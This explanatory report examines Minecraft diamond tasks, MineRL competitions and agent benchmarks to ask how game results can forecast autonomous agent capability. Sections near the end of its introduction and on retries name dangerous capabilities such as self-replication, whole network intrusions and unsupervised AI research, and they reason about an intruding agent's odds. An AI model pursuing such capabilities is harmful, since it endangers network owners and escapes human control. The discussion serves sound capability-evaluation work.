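# Lessons from long-horizon game challenges for forecasting autonomous agent capability

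## The tasks, the terms and the forecasting question

Long-horizon game challenges are computer games that researchers use to test whether a learning system can reach a goal that takes thousands of correct actions. The best documented one comes from Minecraft, in which the player roams a randomly generated world of one-metre blocks, breaks them, and turns the materials into tools. In the diamond task, the player starts with nothing and has to obtain a single diamond. No learned system managed this in the first competition devoted to it, in 2019. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four copies of a general-purpose model have since finished the whole game. That history interests AI forecasters because some of the tasks they worry about most are also long, and nobody can responsibly run those to the end to see whether a system succeeds.

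### From log to diamond

A player gets nothing from breaking diamond ore with anything weaker than an iron pickaxe, so most of the task is making one. Iron ore takes a stone pickaxe to mine and a furnace to smelt. The stone pickaxe and the furnace both require cobblestone, which the player can't collect with bare hands, so the player needs a wooden pickaxe first. Making that takes planks, sticks and a crafting table, since the crafting grid in the player's inventory is too small for a pickaxe. All of the wood comes from logs, which the player gets by hitting trees.

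*NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rules of that first contest. An agent could earn a reward for each of the twelve items, but only once per episode (one attempt at the game).

| Item | What the player needs for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | a tree | 1 |
| Planks | a log | 2 |
| Stick | planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | crafting table, 3 planks, 2 sticks | 8 |
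| Cobblestone | wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Stone pickaxe | crafting table, 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | 32 |
| Furnace | crafting table, 8 cobblestone | 32 |
| Iron ore | stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | furnace, iron ore, fuel | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | crafting table, 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | 256 |
| Diamond | iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

A perfect episode earns 1,571 points, and one that gets everything except the diamond earns 547. Sticks and the crafting table both come from planks and do not depend on each other, and the same goes for the furnace and the stone pickaxe, which both come from cobblestone, so the longest chain of dependent items has ten items. Quantities matter as well as order. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (2023) includes a run in which a language model has to replan after trying to build a furnace with six cobblestones instead of the required eight.

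The competition capped episodes at 18,000 actions, or 15 minutes at the game's 20 actions a second. Experienced players need less time than that, according to Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, gave proficient players a harder goal, a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds. Fewer than half of the attempts succeeded within 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, cite that study for the time to a first diamond, which it did not measure. The median player in the Baker study had a crafting table after 50 seconds and stone tools after 2.3 minutes, so nearly all of the time goes into getting iron and diamonds.

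### The terms

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation, acts, and observes the result. In the 2019 competition, the agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image and a count of the relevant items in its inventory, and it responded with a movement, a turn of the camera or a command such as "craft planks". Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. An untrained agent acts more or less at random until it happens to obtain a log and receives a reward. The training procedure then makes the actions that led to the reward more likely.

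This works poorly when the reward is sparse, meaning that many actions pass between rewards. Guss and colleagues built a small companion task with a sparse and a dense version. In both, the agent has to walk to a spot 64 metres away. The sparse version gives it 100 points only on arrival, while the dense version rewards it immediately for every bit of distance it closes. The diamond task falls between the two. It rewards the agent for each of eleven earlier items, which serve as milestones, or intermediate achievements that the longer task requires. Researchers usually still call the task sparse, because twelve rewards over 18,000 actions leave long stretches without any.

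Human demonstrations can help a model learn when rewards are rare. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, with or without a record of the keys they pressed. The competition's organisers gave entrants more than 60 million recorded moments of play, about 830 hours in total, each pairing what the player saw with what the player did. Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the action a human took in each situation, without using rewards. Scheller and colleagues, who came third, first trained a model by behavioural cloning and then improved it with reinforcement learning.

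Pretraining is training on a large, general body of data before any training on the task itself. Baker and colleagues trained their model to imitate about 70,000 hours of internet videos of people playing Minecraft before they rewarded it for obtaining any items. A language model's pretraining is broader because it covers text on almost every subject, presumably including many Minecraft guides.

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, so an agent can practise on predicted outcomes. Hafner and colleagues' agent, DreamerV3, has one network that predicts the outcomes of possible actions, another that estimates how much reward each outcome will lead to, and a third that picks the actions.

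A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies observations, tools, memory and a way to act. In the 2026 run, the model wrote a short program, an open-source library called Mineflayer carried it out in the game, and the harness returned text giving the player's position, health and inventory, or the error that had stopped the program. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of, and much of it consists of improving the harness.

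### Three kinds of long horizon

People call a task "long-horizon" because it takes many actions, many steps that each depend on an earlier one, or a long time for a person to complete. These properties often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

Baker and colleagues count 60 consecutive attack actions to get one log from a tree with a mouse and keyboard. The horizon of that task is 60 actions, one dependent step or three seconds of human time, depending on the unit. For an agent that writes programs, with each program counted as one action, the same task is only part of an action. A typical program in the 2026 run instructed the player to walk to a location and mine every iron ore within 16 blocks.

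Luck can also reduce the number of dependent steps. According to Fandom's Minecraft wiki, a village toolsmith's chest has a 41.2% chance of containing an iron pickaxe in the current Java edition. A player who starts near a chest that contains one can skip every step from the log to the ingot. That leaves two steps, taking the pickaxe and mining the diamond, though the walking and digging may still take thousands of actions.

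For the whole game, the number of steps and the human completion time both depend on how they are measured. Faldor and colleagues chart thirteen dependent steps from bare hands to the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, but elsewhere they write of "thousands of dependent steps". Both counts are defensible, since a step can be a stage of the game or one of the 2,783 programs that the agents wrote. The four agents, playing on Easy difficulty, took a little over 27 hours. Faldor and colleagues quote a median of 45 hours for human players, while the speedrun record in a random world is under seven minutes. Whether the agents were slow therefore depends on which human time is used for comparison.

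This matters for forecasting because one of the most common measures of AI progress defines task length by human time alone. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure doesn't count how many actions the task took or how many of its steps depended on earlier ones, so a game record in actions does not convert directly into a time horizon.

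### What "solved" leaves out

All ten DreamerV3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond at some point in their 100 million actions of training. At the end of training, 0.4% of episodes produced one. Saying that the system "collects diamonds" could refer to either result.

The controls also differ between systems. DreamerV3 had ready-made crafting commands. It also had an easier setting for breaking blocks, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random seldom holds a key down long enough to break one. Baker and colleagues kept the ordinary mouse and keyboard, even for dragging items across the crafting menu. Agents that act through Mineflayer avoid nearly all of this low-level control. In *VistaWise*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) object that such interfaces give the agent an exact description of its surroundings and high-level moves such as chopping logs, and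 that many environments offer neither. Their language-model agent works the mouse and keyboard through a library of prepared skills, and obtained diamonds in 33% of attempts.

The help an agent is allowed can determine whether it succeeds at all. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) required agents to learn from recordings alone, without practising in the live game. Under that rule, the VPT agent of Baker and colleagues got as far as sticks in 53% of hour-long episodes and found no diamonds. With live practice and a reward for each item, a VPT agent found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes.

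| Agent | Controls | Help | Length of attempt | Attempts with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, by Baker and colleagues | mouse and keyboard | internet video, then live practice with a reward per item | 10 minutes | almost 20% |
| DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues | crafting commands, easier block-breaking | no human play; live practice with a reward per item | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4, by Hafner and colleagues | mouse and keyboard | 2,541 hours of recorded play, no live practice, prompts naming the next item | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

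Comparisons with people also depend on the time limit. Baker and colleagues call their agent human-level at mining diamonds because proficient players with the same goal found one in 15% of ten-minute episodes. Those players would surely have done better with twenty minutes. Flaws in the scoring software can also distort results. The DreamerV3 paper reports that the environment its team inherited ended an episode as soon as the agent broke the diamond ore, often before the diamond reached the inventory, so many successes earned no reward.

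Results also differ in the number of runs behind them. The 0.7% for Dreamer 4 comes from 1,000 episodes, or about seven diamonds. The completion of Minecraft in 2026 was a single run. One success in one attempt proves that the task is possible, but at the usual 95% confidence it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. When a system is said to have solved a game, it is therefore worth asking what controls, help and time it had, how many times it tried and how often it succeeded.

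### Three other games

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 platform game whose Atari 2600 version has long been a standard test. The player has to get past ladders, ropes and a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. Hafner and colleagues list scores of 0 for random play, 4,753 for a human gamer and 1,852 for DreamerV3.

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987, displayed in text characters. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of dozens of largely random levels and carry it back out. Death is permanent, so one careless move can end a game after tens of thousands of turns.

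In the early Pokémon games, which date from 1996, the player crosses a large map, raises a team of creatures and defeats a series of champions. This takes a person tens of hours. The games don't require quick reflexes, so a language model can play at its own pace, one button press at a time.

### The forecasting question

A dangerous autonomous capability is the ability to complete, without human help, a long task that could do serious harm. One example is self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto computers it has acquired and keeps itself running there. A system might also carry out an entire attack on a protected network, from first probe to final theft, or do AI research without human researchers and so speed up the development of its successors.

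Minecraft researchers can let an agent fail as often as it likes. Baker and colleagues trained theirs over about 1.3 million episodes, and the four agents of 2026 died 605 times before they won. But a full trial of self-replication would, if it succeeded, release a self-copying system, and a full trial of intrusion on a real network would harm the network's owner. Hafner and colleagues make a milder version of this point about robots, saying that practice by a partly trained agent is often unsafe. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore have to use sealed imitations of the task, or parts of it, and infer the rest. What can a forecaster learn from how agents beat these games about tasks that nobody can safely try in full?

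Suppose a rule had forbidden letting agents mine diamonds, so evaluators could test only as far as the iron pickaxe. Some of the older algorithms compared with DreamerV3 reached that pickaxe, but none ever found a diamond. Dreamer 4 made the pickaxe in 29% of its attempts and got the diamond in 0.7%, about one diamond for every forty pickaxes. VPT made the pickaxe in over 80% and got the diamond in almost 20%, about one for every four, in a sixth of the time. An evaluator with only the pickaxe figures would have correctly ranked VPT above Dreamer 4, but would have put its lead at a little under threefold, when its lead at the diamond was nearly thirtyfold.

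## Theory: why rare rewards over many steps are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that has already earned a reward, so an untrained agent has to find its first reward by luck. In Minecraft, played with a mouse and keyboard, even the easiest reward is very unlikely to come this way. Getting a log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. Baker and colleagues treat each one as a coin toss, which gives a random agent facing a tree a (1/2)^60 chance of success, or about one in a billion billion. At 20 actions a second, starting again after every miss, the agent would need about 3.7 billion years on average.

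### Searching a combination lock

Theorists study this difficulty in a simplified problem called the combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version with a chain of H steps and two possible actions at each. One action leads to the next step, the other ends the attempt, and only the end of the chain pays a reward. A random agent opens the lock with probability 1/2^H, so each extra step doubles the expected number of tries, from about a thousand for ten steps to about a million for twenty. The agent also learns nothing from its failures, because an attempt that goes wrong at step 59 earns zero, the same as one that goes wrong at step 1.

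Directed exploration uses information from attempts that earn no reward. An agent that remembers which states it has reached and which actions it has tried in each can retrace the longest path it knows and try something new at the end. Each failure rules out one wrong action, so a 60-step lock opens by the 61st attempt. Practical algorithms must also handle random outcomes, and many do so by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have rarely tried. *Foundations* proves that the reward such methods lose while learning grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps, whereas undirected search needs exponentially many attempts.

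Experiments on a test called DeepSea confirm this. The agent starts at the top left of a square grid, drops one row per move, and reaches the reward only if it moves right every time. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), an ordinary learning agent got no further than a depth of about 14 in 100,000 episodes. A directed agent, which sought out places where several reward-predicting networks disagreed, solved depths up to 100, and the number of episodes it needed grew with roughly the square of the depth. At depth 250, 99 runs out of 100 reached the goal within a million episodes. The squared growth is much slower than that of the theoretical bounds in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), which grow with the fifth power of the depth for one directed method and the seventh power for another.

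All of these methods rely on the agent recognising when it is somewhere new. This is easy in a grid, but in Minecraft nearly every image on the screen is new to the agent, so novelty is a poor guide to progress.

The time random search takes does not always grow exponentially with the length of a task. Much depends on how far a mistake sets the agent back. The lock is so hard because one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. If a wrong action only moved it back one step, a random agent would reach the end of a 60-step corridor in about 3,700 actions. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies several structural properties of an environment that limit how much experience random exploration needs.

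### Cutting the search into pieces

Milestone rewards turn one long search into several short ones. With a reward after every fifth step of the 60-step lock, the agent faces twelve searches of about 32 tries each, or 384 tries in all, provided it can reliably repeat each stretch once it has found it. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) analyses milestones that an agent can pass only once per episode, much like the items in the 2019 competition. Rewarding them reduced the computation needed to reach the goal, but if there were several routes, the agent might not find the shortest. In Minecraft, an agent that took the shortcut of getting an iron pickaxe from a village chest would miss up to 291 points for the earlier items.

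Badly placed rewards can make learning even harder. *PC-PG* (2020) uses a lock in which each correct step carries a small penalty and a dead end carries none, so an agent that follows the immediate reward learns to go quickly to a dead end.

Even when milestones are well placed, the longest gap between rewards accounts for most of the training an agent needs. The diamond task gives no reward before the first log, so a random agent using human controls gets stuck before the milestones can help it. The task also gives no reward between the iron pickaxe and the diamond.

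### Copying an expert

Behavioural cloning removes the search, because the demonstrations already contain the right actions, but the trained agent's mistakes can compound when it acts alone. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert got into. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where ε no longer describes its error rate, and it may keep making mistakes until the end. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is about Tε, and that mistake can lead to mistakes on up to T steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved the resulting quadratic bound of T²ε extra mistakes. An agent that errs once in 10,000 steps would average 0.1 mistakes in a 1,000-step task if its mistakes stayed isolated, but the bound allows up to 100.

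*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, in which the agent acts, the expert marks the right action for each situation the agent reached, and the agent retrains on everything collected so far. Its error rate, ε, is now measured on the situations it actually meets. Over T steps, the agent's shortfall relative to the expert falls to about uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

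So u measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. If an expert could correct any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only linearly with the length of the task. But when a mistake is final, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can consult an expert.

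These results made plain cloning look like a method for short tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the outlook is often better. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's action, and which most practitioners already use. They also counted errors by the episode instead of by the step. An agent that matches the expert throughout an episode loses nothing, and one that departs anywhere loses at most R, the largest total reward an episode can pay. It is therefore enough to limit the chance of any departure at all. For n demonstrations by an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

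8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner can pick from. T does not appear. If a task pays once, at the end, R is fixed and the length drops out. If every step pays, R grows with T and the cost is linear, as with DAgger in its favourable case. The older bound remains correct for a given per-step error. It just gives too gloomy an estimate of how many demonstrations the learner needs.

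Foster and colleagues checked this on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, and found that the agent's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The result requires a learner that uses largely the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern systems do, and a consistent expert, which human players are not. With an inconsistent expert and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. If the total reward is fixed, the number doesn't depend on the length even with an inconsistent expert, but halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations.

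The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A Minecraft player may walk back to a cave seen twenty minutes earlier, and a network that sees only the last few seconds of play cannot copy that. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can then compound with length again. In some of its examples, the best policy the learner can represent is only slightly wrong at any length, but standard training picks one whose error grows in proportion to length. The methods that avoid this growth take too much computation to be practical.

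Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, can make imitation harder still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the errors of broad classes of imitation algorithms compound exponentially, and longer demonstrations do not help. Imitation over thousands of steps is therefore possible in theory, but not guaranteed to work in any particular game.

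### Practising in a model, and starting with better odds

A world model lets an agent practise without playing the real game, but the agent learns from a slightly wrong version of it. *Foundations* bounds the resulting error with the simulation lemma. If the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most ε at each step, then the value of a given policy in the model differs from its value in the real game by at most Tε, where T is the number of steps. With an error of 0.1% per step, the difference is at most 10 percentage points over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound reaches 100 points, which is the full range of possible values, so it no longer tells us how accurate the model's estimate is.

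Designers can limit the problem by simulating only short stretches of play in the model and using a learned estimate for the reward beyond them, which is one use of DreamerV3's second network. Training also favours policies whose reward the model overestimates, because it searches among many policies and keeps the one that does best in the model. The lemma doesn't account for this because it concerns a single given policy. A world model also doesn't remove the need to find the first reward, since it has little basis for predicting diamonds if neither the agent's own play nor any recording has included one.

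Pretraining can raise the probability of the right action at each step. Collecting the log takes sixty steps, so an agent that attacks with probability 50% at each step needs about 10^18 tries. At 90% it needs about 560, and at 99% fewer than two. The number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but at 99% the base is so close to one that sixty steps hardly matter. The model that Baker and colleagues trained on internet videos made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour before they gave it any rewards, while their hired players made 5.44. The model played poorly, but one table about every five hours gives reinforcement learning some successful behavior to strengthen. A language model that has read the recipes has a different advantage, since it does not have to discover that it needs planks before it can make a pickaxe.

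### The product rule and sudden success

Once an agent has found every step, it still has to get them all right in one attempt. If a task has N steps and the agent completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^N.

| Success per link | 3 links | 6 links | 12 links | 24 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% | 0.000006% |
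| 60% | 22% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.0005% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% | 79% |

Small differences in reliability per link make a large difference to the success rate over a long chain. Raising reliability from 90% to 95% per link nearly doubles the success rate over 12 links and more than triples it over 24. An agent needs 99.93% reliability per link to have an even chance of completing 1,000 links.

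The table also shows how an agent that improves steadily over several years can seem to become capable of a long task suddenly. As its success rate per link rises from 50% to 70%, it gets through three links far more often, but even at 70% it completes only about one in seventy 12-link attempts. When the rate per link rises from 80% to 99%, its success rate over 12 links jumps from 7% to 89%. An evaluator who ran 100 attempts when the agent was at 60% per link would most likely have seen no successes, and might have concluded that the task was beyond it.

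The agent in this example improved gradually. The logarithm of its success rate is N times the logarithm of p, so the improvement is gradual on a logarithmic scale, and someone who tracked the individual steps could have predicted it. Reinforcement learning can also cause a real jump. Until the agent finds its first diamond, training has no diamond reward to work with. Afterwards, training can strengthen the behavior that led to the diamond, and the success rate may climb quickly even though success rates on earlier milestones barely change.

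Forecasting from milestones also assumes that the links are about equally hard, and in the diamond task they are not. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes a largely hand-programmed agent that made an iron pickaxe in 70% of its runs. The pickaxe is the eleventh of the twelve rewarded items, so the agent's average success rate was about 97% per item. If the diamond, the twelfth item, had been equally hard to get, the agent would have got one in 68% of runs, but it did so in 10%.

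### A half-life for agents

The product rule requires somebody to decide what counts as a link. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version that avoids this by measuring length in human working time. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task, which is called a constant hazard rate. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If T₅₀ is the length of task it completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

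S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour ones. By the same formula, the task length an agent can manage at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the length it can manage at q. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it, or 52 seconds for an agent with a one-hour half-life.

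Ord tried the constant-hazard model on results from METR, a research organisation that times people and AI agents on the same tasks, most of them in software. It fitted the agents about as well as the more complicated curve METR uses. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, the 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon, against the predicted 0.32. The constant-hazard model fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 0.4% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at fixing a subtask that went wrong, or that the figures mix people of different ability.

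In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He used a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter k equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is smaller if the hazard falls as the task goes on. Fits to the METR data gave a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed at 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard, but its 99% horizon would be about three seconds instead of 52. Ord also noted that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and implies a 99% horizon twenty times as long, so nobody really knows how long a task these agents can do with high reliability.

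A falling curve of this kind can appear even if agents do not become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of fifteen minutes. The agent succeeds at 45% of one-hour tasks overall. A single constant hazard fitted to that result would predict 4% success at four hours, but the true figure is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that every Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks in which the hazard rises.

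Repeating the same task gives more information. If the hazard is constant, an agent succeeds twice in a row at a one-hour task exactly as often as it succeeds once at a comparable two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, two successes at the short task are more likely than one at the long task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models. In the newer release, that finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks with times from human baselines. The apparent rise might also mean only that longer tasks are harder per minute, and the finding rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data.

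Zhao concludes that settling the matter requires repeated runs of the same task, cut off at several lengths. Games with milestones provide nearly the same evidence. To get a diamond in Minecraft, an agent must first get a log, a furnace and an iron pickaxe, so researchers can see where in the task attempts fail.

### Mistakes an agent can repair, and mistakes it cannot

Assuming that links are independent can make the estimated success rate too high or too low. Suppose an agent completes each link 99% of the time in easy worlds and 81% of the time in hard ones, and that the two are equally common. Its average is 90% per link, so the product rule predicts a 28% success rate over 12 links. Its real success rate is 48%, because it completes all 12 links about 89% of the time in easy worlds and 8% of the time in hard ones.

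Evaluators avoid this error if they measure each link's success rate only in the attempts that reached it, because the product of those rates is by definition the overall success rate. They can't do this when they test the parts of a dangerous task separately, and the fresh start they give the agent for each part may be easier than the position it would really be in. An agent that reaches the diamond level with little health and a worn pickaxe will do worse than one just placed there. Multiplying the success rates from separate tests would then overestimate the overall success rate.

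Retries usually matter more than either effect. If an agent completes each link 90% of the time, a second try at each link raises its chance per link to 99% and its chance of completing 12 links from 28% to 89%. But the agent has to notice that it failed, and the second try must not fail for the same reason as the first. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which, in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A model that has failed a task once will therefore often fail it again.

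Some failures may be fatal, meaning that they end the attempt. If each try at a link succeeds with probability s, is fatal with probability f and otherwise does no harm, an agent with unlimited tries completes the link with probability s/(s + f). An agent that succeeds on 50% of its tries and makes a fatal error on 1% completes 12 links 79% of the time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tries, but for which every failure is fatal, completes them 28% of the time. When there is time to try again, the ratio of fatal errors to successes matters much more than the overall error rate.

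Most mistakes in Minecraft are recoverable. A missed swing at a tree wastes a few seconds, and the four agents that finished the game in 2026 recovered from 605 deaths. NetHack fits the plain product rule more closely because death is permanent.

Somebody who wants to cause harm may also be able to restart the whole task. At 28% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough. But if an intruder sets off an alarm, the defenders may fix the vulnerability that later attempts would have relied on. To apply the product rule to an intrusion, an evaluator would need to know how often a failure at each step alerts the defenders, as well as how often the agent succeeds.

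## Competitions: three years of searching for a diamond

In theory, an agent with little practice and rare rewards learns slowly unless human demonstrations give it a head start. MineRL, a yearly contest held alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS from 2019 to 2021, tested this on the diamond task. Its organisers worried that fewer and fewer researchers could afford the field's leading methods. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021) mentions OpenAI Five, which trained on more than 11,000 years of play in the game Dota 2. MineRL limited each agent to eight million actions, or about 111 hours of play.

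### The rules

Entrants could also train on the human demonstrations, and the organisers had reason to think they would need them. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), the proposal for the first contest, reports a trial on a side task in which people always collect all 64 logs. Two reinforcement-learning agents trained without demonstrations averaged fewer than four logs, no better than an agent acting at random. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the demonstrations, averaged about 44.

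In the final round, teams handed in their training code, and the organisers ran it from scratch. The organisers deleted every file over four megabytes so that nobody could submit a network trained beforehand, and they changed the look of the game's blocks so that an agent tuned to the usual colours would fail (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*).

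The rules banned hand-written behaviour, such as programming an agent to switch from chopping to crafting once it had enough logs. But the 2019 rules let teams simplify the controls, and all of the top nine did so, for instance by removing actions that human players almost never used.

In 2020, the organisers made this much harder. They trained a neural network to turn each action and each inventory reading into a list of 64 numbers with no obvious meaning (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*). The agent still saw the ordinary picture of the game, but its makers no longer knew which numbers meant "craft planks". Many teams responded by sorting the recorded human actions by similarity into groups, often about a hundred of them, and having the agent choose among the groups.

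The 2021 contest kept these rules for its research track and added an open track, where entrants could write behaviour by hand, see the real actions and train for as long as they liked.

### Scores that do not form a trend

| Contest | Actions and inventory | Training limit | Winning score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | readable | 8 million actions | 61.61 | none |
| 2020 | disguised | 8 million actions | 39.55 | none |
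| 2021, research track | disguised | 8 million actions | 76.97 | none |
| 2021, open track | readable | none | 645.55 | 21 in 100 episodes |

The 2019 contest drew 662 submissions. According to Milani and colleagues, the winning team reached "the penultimate prerequisite item", which could mean the iron ingot. The proposal for the next contest describes it as the penultimate item to the goal, which would make it the iron pickaxe, the last item before the diamond. Either way, this was the team's best result in 100 episodes. The team's average score was 61.61, slightly less than the 67 points an agent earns by getting as far as a stone pickaxe without making a furnace.

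Scores under restricted rules fell in 2020 and then recovered, but the fall may not mean that the field got worse, because the organisers disguised the actions that year. A team called cit-ec.de originally won the 2020 contest with 72.51, but the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules, which left 39.55 as the best valid score. The average of the top nine teams fell from 25.84 in 2019 to 16.42 in 2020, but the second figure still includes the disqualified team. Without that team's points, it would be 8.4.

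The 2020 contest and the 2021 research track are easier to compare because both disguised the actions and allowed the same amount of practice. The winning score nearly doubled between them, which is decent evidence of better methods. The real improvement may have been larger. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021), which describes the 2021 winner, reports that an update to the contest software lowered many teams' scores and that the winning agent averaged over 100 points on the older version.

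Small differences between scores mean little. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes the entry that came fifth in 2019. In later tests, stopping the training at a better moment was alone enough to raise its average score from 9.5 to 13.1. The reward scale adds to the noise, since a single diamond in 100 episodes would have raised the average by about 10 points.

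### Where the learned agents dropped out

*SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), by the 2020 winners, reports the furthest item their agent reached in each of its 200 official episodes. Lin and colleagues report the success rate at each stage among the attempts that reached it, so the figures in the 2021 column are products of those rates.

| Item | Mao and colleagues, 2020 | Lin and colleagues, 2021 |
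|---|---|---|
| Log | 64% | 92% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 46% | 88% |
| Cobblestone | 36% | 85% |
| Furnace | 31% | 74% |
| Iron ore | 7% | 34% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 4% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% |

The 2021 column would give an average score of about 110, so it probably comes from the team's own tests rather than from the official run that scored 76.97.

The 2020 agent often failed at the start. In 72 episodes it never got a log, in many cases because it began in water, in a desert or on a cliff. Some of the remaining attempts failed at each later stage, and more than three quarters of those that had a furnace never got iron ore. The zeros for items after iron ore are partly due to a decision by the team. Because so few attempts got that far, better play afterwards would have added little to the score, so the team left the later items to random actions instead of building a specialised agent for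 them.

By 2021, agents completed the early stages fairly reliably, and most failures came in finding iron ore or making the iron pickaxe. Of the attempts that had a furnace, 46% found iron ore, and 11% of those went on to make an iron pickaxe. An earlier agent that learned only from demonstrations had usually failed at a similar point. Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues came second in 2019 without using any of the eight million actions for training. A stronger version that they built afterwards, described in *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020), made a stone pickaxe in 82% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in about 1%.

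Less successful agents got stuck much earlier. Kanervisto and colleagues, who organised the 2021 contest, plotted how often the leading entries obtained each item. They point to a sharp drop at the wooden pickaxe among the research-track agents, but not for the open-track winner. The research-track winner's own figures show hardly any drop there, so it occurred mainly in the other research-track entries.

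### The same teams under different rules

A team called WinOrGoHome won the open track. It gave its agent 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and designed more detailed rewards to lead the agent from item to item. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on about 2.5 billion frames, or nearly four years of play, which is more than 300 times the research track's limit.

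The agent found a diamond in 21 of its 100 test episodes. The scoring rules also allow an estimate of how often it made an iron pickaxe. Even if every diamond episode earned the full 1,571 points, the other 79 must have averaged about 400. An episode without an iron pickaxe earns at most 291, so at least 34 of the 79 must have included one. By the same reasoning, at most 57 did. In total, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 55 to 78 episodes and found a diamond in roughly a third of those.

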